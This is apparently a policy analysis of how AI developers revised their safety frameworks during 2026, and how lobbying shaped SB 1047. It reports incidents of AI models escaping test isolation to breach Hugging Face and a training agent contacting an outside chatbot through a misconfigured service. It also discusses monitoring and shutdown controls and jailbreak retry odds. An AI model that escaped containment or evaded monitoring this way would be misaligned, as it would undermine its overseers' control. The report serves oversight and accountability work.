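To double the rate of progress, a company would have to achieve 81-fold growth in a single year. Suppose AI helps researchers make two years' worth of efficiency gains in one year, a ninefold gain, while computing power still grows threefold. Total growth is then 27-fold, or a year and a half of progress (9<sup>1.5</sup> = 27). The researchers have doubled their output, but the company is well short of the April threshold.

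Anthropic said on its website that the April updates did not significantly change the substance of the policy. In the changelog, it also called them mostly clarifications, but said that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent. The changelog is more accurate, because on one natural reading of the February threshold, a company could have crossed it without crossing the April one.

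#### The July revision

In July, Anthropic also decided that it would not count a case where AI keeps progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it, but a steady trend might continue, and Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of a runaway process. The decision fits that purpose, but the case is still worrying because the pace could double very quickly if whatever was slowing progress went away, for example if a chip shortage ended.

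The July text also uses a more demanding baseline than the February one. Suppose an index of AI capabilities rose 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, then 15 points a year over three generations of models for reasons that had little to do with AI. It now rises 22 points a year because AI is helping. The current pace is more than twice the 2018–2024 average, so it arguably meets the February wording. To meet the July wording, it would have to reach 30, double the 15 points a year that came before AI was helping. The difference could matter in practice because, according to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up.

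The July wording took effect on the 8th, a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in Anthropic's private risk report, but that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The timing does not show that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the company had a sensible reason for the change. To judge the revision properly, an outsider would need to know what estimates Anthropic had when it chose the new wording.

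### What version 3.0 replaced

Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. If a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic needed to have the required safeguards in place and to confirm through a further assessment that they were enough. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say this included a commitment to pause, and they call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far.

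The rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives the current text of three of the thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
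| Helping expert teams develop novel ones | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Fund ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test models for harmful goals, improve internal attacks on the safeguards, and publish the results | Make the same argument for attackers backed by leading states, and for malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

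For the last two rows, Anthropic expects the industry recommendation to require roughly SL4, the second-highest level on a security scale from the research institute RAND. It says it can't commit to following its industry recommendations if other companies don't. It expects to meet the first recommendation continuously, but doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who adapt.

Zvi points out that if the recommendations are what it would take to keep the industry safe, a company that does less is presumably not safe enough by its own analysis. Anthropic answers that no single company can make the industry safe. That is true, but a company can still control how much danger its own models add.

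Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must describe the threats, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the company believes the benefits justify that risk. The Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic says it will grade itself on but does not consider hard commitments. The company says it will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it has failed to reach them.

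Anthropic reports meeting at least one goal early. In February 2026 it set a target date of 1 January 2027 for becoming better at finding ways round its own filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October. The comparison covered only filters for biological weapons, and Anthropic did the grading.

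Later versions gave outsiders more influence but restricted employees' access to unredacted Risk Reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers. The trust and the board must also approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic had promised to show the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but in July it changed this to at least 200 employees. Other staff get a version with few redactions. The company had grown and wanted to keep very sensitive information to a smaller group.

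### A pause that depends on competitors

An appendix to the policy contains what remains of the commitment to pause. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its AI research threshold, and it covers these situations:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
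- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

If Anthropic has a nine-month lead but needs a year to make a model safe enough, the appendix no longer requires it to wait the last three months once a rival has caught up. If Anthropic and a rival are level from the start and the rival's safeguards are poor, the appendix does not require a delay.

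The commitment is therefore weakest when several companies are racing and at least one is careless, which is also when the overall risk is likely to be high. Anthropic thinks a pause would do little good then, because the careless company would carry on and set the pace. It says it would still "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of them applies. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, so "clear evidence" that nobody else is close will be hard to get.

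### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic attributed the rewrite partly to the ambiguity that had weakened its case to governments and competitors. It also said that governments had moved slowly, that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that the higher levels might have required measures no company could achieve alone. RAND considers its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

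Anthropic decided against dealing with this by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, because that would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Openly withdrawing a commitment is better than keeping it in name only, since outsiders can at least see what they have lost.

Competition was the reason that attracted the most attention. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

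Another argument for the change is that it weakens a company's incentive to find that its model falls just short of a threshold. A company that only has to publish a report and carry out its plans can more easily admit that its model has crossed the threshold. But a threshold does less to restrain a company if admitting to crossing it has few consequences.

### The charge of broken promises

Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that it had been easy to think the policy was binding.

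Zvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust such promises in future. He gave the company credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rules. He reads the new version as a plan of action, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

Karnofsky is right that the warning was in the text, so a careful reader could not have thought the commitment was unconditional. But this does not fully answer the charge, because people who chose to work for Anthropic, or argued that voluntary commitments could replace laws, relied on how the company was likely to behave as well as on what it had reserved the right to do. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example has the same problem, since its announcements stop influencing people once they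 expect it to change its mind.

Anthropic also acted on a prediction that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on, a situation that its policy says "has not yet arisen". One advantage of changing the rule early was that no finished model was waiting on the result, since the temptation to bend a rule is strongest when one is. Even so, the company gave up its commitment before finding out whether a pause would have persuaded anyone else to slow down.

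The dispute resumed when Anthropic sold shares to the public. On 18 November 2026, critics including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow endorsed a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories also questioned Anthropic's changes to the policy, including the removal of the commitment to pause. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, and others want it to slow down.

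### The biological threshold

Anthropic has kept its lower biological threshold but changed the higher one, which in March 2025 covered substantial help for state weapons programmes. In May 2026, it reworded the threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this among the changes since the previous report.

Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if it would let a team design and use a new weapon capable of a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse without recruiting a leading specialist. The team is assumed to have several million dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities, and would normally need one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists.

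This is easier to apply than "substantially help", because it specifies who is being helped and what they would otherwise need. It could also apply to a private group without state backing. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's new release cannot raise it.

But the new wording could miss some dangerous models. If a model let leading specialists already employed by a state work twice as fast, the old wording would probably cover it, but the new wording might not, because the model would not have replaced anyone. A model that guides a team through every step except dissemination would not cross the threshold either, because the team would still need a specialist for that step.

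### The crossing of November 2026

The documents for Anthropic's share sale contain the clearest record of what it decided about its AI research threshold. Zinner compared three versions of them. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, when it announced that the threshold had been crossed, it also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

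Investors therefore learned of the crossing from a paragraph in a long filing. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. ETV Bharat reported that on 5 November the co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* story that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its shares began trading. The filing is better evidence, because the Swedish article is machine-written, draws on only the story's headline and introduction, and does not specify which part was activated.

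It is unclear what Anthropic must do after crossing the threshold. The filing said only that Anthropic was evaluating the implications. The plan for this threshold includes security projects, logs and tests, some of which were under way before November. The stricter rules on delays and external reviews apply only if there is a "highly capable" model. For the rule on delays, Anthropic must have such a model or be about to have one. Because Anthropic based its decision on expected models and not on Claude Mythos 5.2, it may have crossed the threshold as a company without having a model that triggers a mandatory external review.

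Anthropic's commitment to delay if it is ahead probably does not apply either. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. That makes it hard for Anthropic to claim clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a new one to improve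 future models.

The measures planned for this threshold in the July policy include neither the delay nor the waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the company's actions first steps towards a voluntary framework that it hopes to formalise. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will sometimes let safety interfere with its business. But because the delay was voluntary, Anthropic can end it without revising the policy.

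Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly one every five or six weeks. At that rate, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of AI research for about a third of the time until the next one was ready. With a 60-day wait, the next model would finish training before researchers could use the previous one.

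## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have revised theirs

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, when it had not yet published the new text, it declared that its model Astra had crossed the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its framework months before it announced that it had crossed a threshold.

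### From four levels to two

OpenAI has published two versions of its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the first, from December 2023, it rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical (OpenAI, 2023). The second, from April 2025, has only two levels, High and Critical (OpenAI, 2025).

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
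| Release | Only if the risk with safeguards is medium or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model |
| Further development | Only if the risk with safeguards is high or lower | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards |
| When to test | As often as needed, including at every doubling of effective compute | Before deployment, and during development if OpenAI foresees a severe risk |
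| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks they are warranted and feasible |

OpenAI said that the "low" and "medium" risk levels had played no operational part in its work. This seems inconsistent with the 2023 text, under which OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower. Removing the "medium" level also removed this threshold for release.

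OpenAI did have a good reason to change the test behind that pass mark. Under the 2023 version, staff ran the same capability tests on a model with and without its safeguards. Suppose Heron refuses all 200 exam questions once its filters are on. Its score falls from 72% to zero and the risk looks low, but anyone who gets round the filters can still use a model that scores 72%. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed. It prefers to test each safeguard separately, for example by measuring how much effort experts need to defeat it, or how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak.

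OpenAI's new test is better, but the standard for passing it is vaguer. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel, makes the final decision and can act without the panel's advice, though the board can overrule the leadership.

The 2025 change log lists twelve changes, including a lower priority for safety drills. It omits the end of the independent audits and the end of retesting at every doubling of effective compute.

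### How the same abilities rank in each version

Comparing the definitions gives a better idea of what the revision did than counting the levels.

| What the model can do | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enable anyone, even without training, to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| Find and confirm, by itself, a way to halve the computation that training needs | Critical | Probably High |
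| Survive and copy itself online with minimal instruction | Critical | Under research, with no level |
| Persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest | Critical | Not covered |
| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |

Four of these five abilities now rank lower or have no rank. OpenAI explained some of the changes. For instance, it moved self-copying models to a list of research topics because it considered its understanding of them too immature for a formal threshold.

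OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks because it did not meet a new set of conditions. A tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that many problems with persuasion needed society-wide solutions, and that it would deal with the rest through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The conditions help to keep the framework focused on catastrophes, but they also exclude some serious harms by definition. For example, a model could change how a country votes too slowly to count as an immediate risk. The removal was easy to overlook, and sixteen months later Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed persuasion among the framework's high-risk areas.

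By contrast, OpenAI tightened the cyber threshold by lowering the capability needed to reach Critical. In 2023, a model reached Critical if it could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which is close to impossible to demonstrate. The 2025 wording requires "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model can also reach Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks when given only a broad goal. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, it described an ability to attack many well-protected systems. That ability alone would not have met the 2023 threshold. The change log does not mention this tightening either.

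In the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical threshold for AI research if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and the company can sustain that pace for several months. That fivefold speedup is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling, although the two companies measure progress differently. OpenAI's High threshold is much easier to reach. A model meets it by helping every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and OpenAI then requires stronger security.

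### The clause on rivals

The 2025 version says what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It can adjust its own safeguards in that area, but first it has to confirm "rigorously" that this has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

- The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
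- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if attackers can get the same help from another model, OpenAI's filters may inconvenience researchers without preventing many attacks. The conditions are meant to prevent what OpenAI calls a race to the bottom.

They would stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but would still let it weaken its safeguards each time a rival released a model with weaker ones. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 50%. OpenAI could lower its own filter to 60%. If another developer then released a model that blocks 20%, OpenAI could go down to 30%. Its filter would still block more than the weaker rival's each time, but the number of dangerous requests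 it let through out of 1,000 would rise from 10 to 400, then to 700.

The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but it is weakest in the situation OpenAI wrote the clause for. Once a rival's poorly protected model is available, OpenAI can argue that its own relaxation adds little risk. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether to compare the new risk with the original level or the level after the last adjustment, so several small increases could each pass and still add up to a large one.

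Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of the three conditions, because it would let outsiders add up the changes and object. It would work better if OpenAI also had to compare every adjustment with the original safeguards and restore those safeguards once the rival improved.

Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework attaches none of the three conditions to this step, so a rival's poor safeguards could influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI having to announce any adjustment.

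OpenAI responded to its concerns about Astra by tightening its controls on the model, although it might have had grounds to relax them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* quotes Nick Mo, the head of a security company, who said that open models already had similar capabilities and that attackers were using versions without safety training. If OpenAI had confirmed this, it could have considered using the clause.

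### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also change what its framework requires in practice by choosing how to read it. In a February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, critics said a High rating for cyberattacks was enough to trigger safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said the model also needed to have long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack through a long series of actions without human direction.

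The framework lists each threshold in a table, with the risk in one column and the safeguards in another. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, and does not mention autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", is in the risk column, where it introduces a warning that a model with long-range autonomy could get round the company's monitoring and so undermine its control of every other risk.

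The critics' reading fits the wording better, because a requirement without a stated condition normally applies to everything in its row. But the safeguard addresses the risk described beside it, so OpenAI's reading fits the apparent purpose. A separate table on autonomy does not resolve this, because it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities", which could refer to all such models or only to autonomous ones.

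The two sides were closer in practice than this suggests. According to an appendix, OpenAI can satisfy the requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. The critics read the requirement to mean that OpenAI had to make this case, with evidence, to the Safety Advisory Group, while OpenAI read it to mean that it had to do so only once there were signs of autonomy. They therefore disagreed mainly about the burden of proof, which matters a great deal when the tests for autonomy are still immature.

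OpenAI settled the ambiguity in its own favour when it had a model to release. It may always have understood the text this way, but GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had launched as High for cyberattacks, so no earlier practice could confirm that. US nuclear regulators must justify a new staff interpretation that imposes work on a licensed plant, just as they would a new rule. OpenAI's framework has no similar procedure. It lets the Safety Advisory Group decide which models the framework covers, but does not require OpenAI to publish or defend a new interpretation of its requirements.

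### Astra reaches Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the main model involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

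This exposed a weakness in using capability thresholds alone. Developers test a model to find out whether it needs stronger safeguards, so they run the test before those safeguards are required. If the model is more capable than they expected, testing it may be more dangerous than anything else they do with it.

Astra was not involved in the break-in. When OpenAI announced its doubts about the model on 7 August, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI took the same cautious approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

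The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". An appendix describes security controls for High models in some detail, but OpenAI had left the Critical standard for later. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. When Astra approached that level, the framework therefore still did not describe the safeguards that would allow work to resume after a halt.

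OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August, saying the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. In May, OpenAI (2026) had said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra.

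OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for about two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for it. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers.

The framework did influence OpenAI, which acted despite uncertainty, paused some work and publicly placed its own model at the highest level, all of which caused delays. But OpenAI decided what counted as sufficient for a Critical model within four weeks of its first warning, when it already had a nearly finished model. The AEC was in a similar position in 1971, when it wrote its interim criteria for emergency cooling with applications already pending.

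If OpenAI had written detailed safeguards for a model like Astra in April 2025, they might have been badly wrong. It could still have decided some things that did not depend on the model, such as who outside the company would review the safeguards and how hard those reviewers would try to defeat them.

### Pauses and safety cases

An incident, rather than a threshold, caused the most complete halt, which came after Astra's release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the small Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run exploited a badly configured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring noticed within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluating its most capable models until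 1 October.

In August, OpenAI promised monitoring that would raise an alert within 30 minutes and use about 20% extra computation. The monitoring met the 30-minute target in September, but the response was much too slow. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. Control Room would have helped in September once someone had decided to stop the job, but it doesn't speed up that decision.

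OpenAI also began to require safety cases. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case.

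The new rule is stricter than the 2025 framework, which concentrates on releases and large-scale internal use. It also covers training and experiments, the stages at which the July and September incidents happened. How much protection it provides will depend on what a safety case has to prove and who approves it. A company that runs thousands of research jobs could easily attach the same general document to most of them, and the Nimrod's safety case showed that approval provides little protection when nobody reads the document critically.

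On 18 November, OpenAI described its controls as a whole in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next.

| Stage | Main protections |
|---|---|
| Research | No connection to the live internet, several layers of isolation, monitoring of all output from frontier models |
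| Use by staff | Alignment tests before the model leaves isolation, filters against misuse, continued monitoring |
| Public release | More tests, outside testing for the most capable models, investigation of suspicious users |

OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so isolation and monitoring matter most at that stage, 日本時事新聞 reports. In the next stage, internal use, staff give the model access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI mostly considered internal use once a model had reached High or Critical. The new account makes internal use a separate stage with its own review.

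The account is less definite about who makes these decisions. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check them, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation oversees them, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews the reports on every covered deployment. OpenAI may intend to keep that duty and add to it, but a description of current practice does not commit the company as a framework does.

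### The missing replacement

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. In September it said it was still working on a framework to codify the use of safety cases. Between 7 October and 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed posts including Control Room and several reports on new models, but no new framework. The April 2025 text therefore remained the public standard for OpenAI's models more than three months after the company had called it outdated.

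In that time, OpenAI tightened isolation, monitoring and the paperwork required before a job starts, and improved its ability to stop a job. These are operating practices, which it can change again without revising a framework. It left open the wording of the thresholds, the standard for Critical safeguards and the future of the clause on rivals. This order is defensible, since a company that has just had a break-in should fix its isolation before it edits a document. But outsiders have less to hold the company to when a practice is described only in blog posts.

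It's also unclear who is responsible for the rewrite. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July and called this streamlining before a possible stock market listing. The 2023 framework gave the team many duties, including writing monthly reports and proposing changes, and each proposal had to include the evidence for and against it. The 2025 version no longer mentions the team, so dissolving it did not break any written rule. OpenAI has said outside organisations will take part in the revision.

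On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine questions such as whether its models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its commitments. That gap matters more while OpenAI is rewriting those commitments.

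In their post of 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed thresholds of a different kind for the whole industry. A company could pass each one only after proving that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman would judge capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. For the first threshold, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does.

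Perplexity has an advantage over an exam like Heron's because it measures general ability, so evaluators don't have to guess in advance which dangerous task to test. But they can't tell from a low figure whether a model can break into a power station. Pachocki accepts that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures, and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Compute thresholds don't capture those improvements either. OpenAI published its own models' figures to help create a shared measure, but it calculated them with internal software, so nobody else can verify them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

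### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

In February 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research covered a model that had made AI progress substantially faster, with "2x" as an example. In September 2025, the company dropped the figure but kept the reference to a substantial acceleration.

Removing the "2x" example could make the threshold stricter or looser. An acceleration of 1.9 times falls just short of "2x", but most people would call it substantial. However, the company could now describe a 2.5-fold acceleration as insubstantial without contradicting its own text. The figure never bound the company tightly, because it was only an example, but it gave outsiders a reference point for disagreeing. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction when it replaced "dramatically" with a doubling, which made the argument about whether it had crossed its threshold more precise.

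The September revision also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two companies were considering much the same danger in the same year, so the evidence was compatible with either decision. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be sudden or irreversible probably explains much of the difference.

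xAI has given actual pass marks, which makes its framework unusually easy to check. Under its version of August 2025, a model could go into service if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

Easy to check does not mean strict. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. The mark for restricted questions sounds safer, but an attacker can keep trying. If each new wording of a request has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance that at least one of 20 wordings works is:

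1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

In practice the attempts would not be independent. A model that refuses one wording will often refuse similar ones, but a skilled attacker also learns from each refusal. A low average rate of answers is therefore weak evidence that a determined person will fail. xAI used MASK to assess the danger of a model escaping human control, but MASK measures honesty in conversation, which is only loosely related to that danger.

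When a company revises its framework, published numbers make the change clear. If xAI changed its limit from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, anyone could see that it had doubled the share of dangerous questions a model may answer. When a company changes "substantial" to "significant", readers can disagree about whether the standard has changed at all. OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its framework does not publish them, so it could change one without outsiders noticing.

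Meta's April 2026 revision, by contrast, mostly adds commitments. But it also changes "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. Neither the number of edits nor that one change is enough to show whether Meta's policy became stricter or looser overall.

The line is less of a reversal than it seems, because the 2025 version already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The newer wording makes release the default instead of refusal, so its effect depends largely on how effective the mitigations have to be. If Meta still requires the risk to fall to moderate, little has changed for a model whose safeguards work. The change would matter for a model whose safeguards only partly work, which Meta would have kept internal under the 2025 wording.

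## How developers' negotiation has changed AI laws and codes

Meta changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" in its own framework without needing anyone's agreement, but a developer that wants to change a law has to persuade the people writing it. Bills in California and New York originally banned the release of models with an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. The final laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers pressed for much of this change, but some of the revisions fixed real faults, and a few made the rules stricter.

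### How developers influence lawmakers

Developers know far more about their models than lawmakers do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how, as a result, policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. When a company tells a legislator that a proposed test is unworkable, it may be right, but the legislator has few ways to check.

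Developers also comment on drafts, much as the nuclear industry's trade association did when it sent the AEC a complete rewrite of the first reactor criteria. They can threaten to leave a market, as Sam Altman did in May 2023 when he said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days. Developers can also refuse to sign a code if it is voluntary.

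Developers' voluntary practices can also become legal requirements. According to the legislative findings in New York's amended law, major developers have "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The law makes such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how this influence could turn into regulatory capture, defined as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. By this definition, lobbying that improves a law is not capture, and neither is a harmful law that companies had no part in.

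Researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

Experts in 15 of the interviews described agenda-setting, such as telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China, or offering a company's own safety policy as the default. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine. Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older theory of capture, in which companies use regulation to affect competition. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies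 might want their existing practices written into law, since this would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US AI policy at that point. The interviews are useful evidence of how lobbying works, because so little of it is public. They are weaker evidence of how much it achieves, since they record the opinions of a small group, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and predate all the state laws discussed below. Wei and colleagues also cite a count showing that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, but this measures the amount of lobbying rather than its effect. Successive versions of a bill at least show exactly what changed.

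### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it originally covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well. An amendment then dropped the performance clause and limited the bill to models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Zvi considered this a severe weakening in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

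The performance clause would have caught efficient models that stayed below the compute threshold. But it was hard to apply, because a developer had to predict how a model would perform before training it. The cost condition was clearer and reassured small companies, but it would have covered less as computing became cheaper. With chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs:

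10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $139 million

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a state agency could update the compute threshold from 2027, but it could not lower the $100 million cost threshold, which would only rise with inflation. If the price of computing halved, a training run that had cost about $138 million would cost about $69 million, and the bill would no longer cover the resulting model, although it would be just as capable.

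#### From assurance to care

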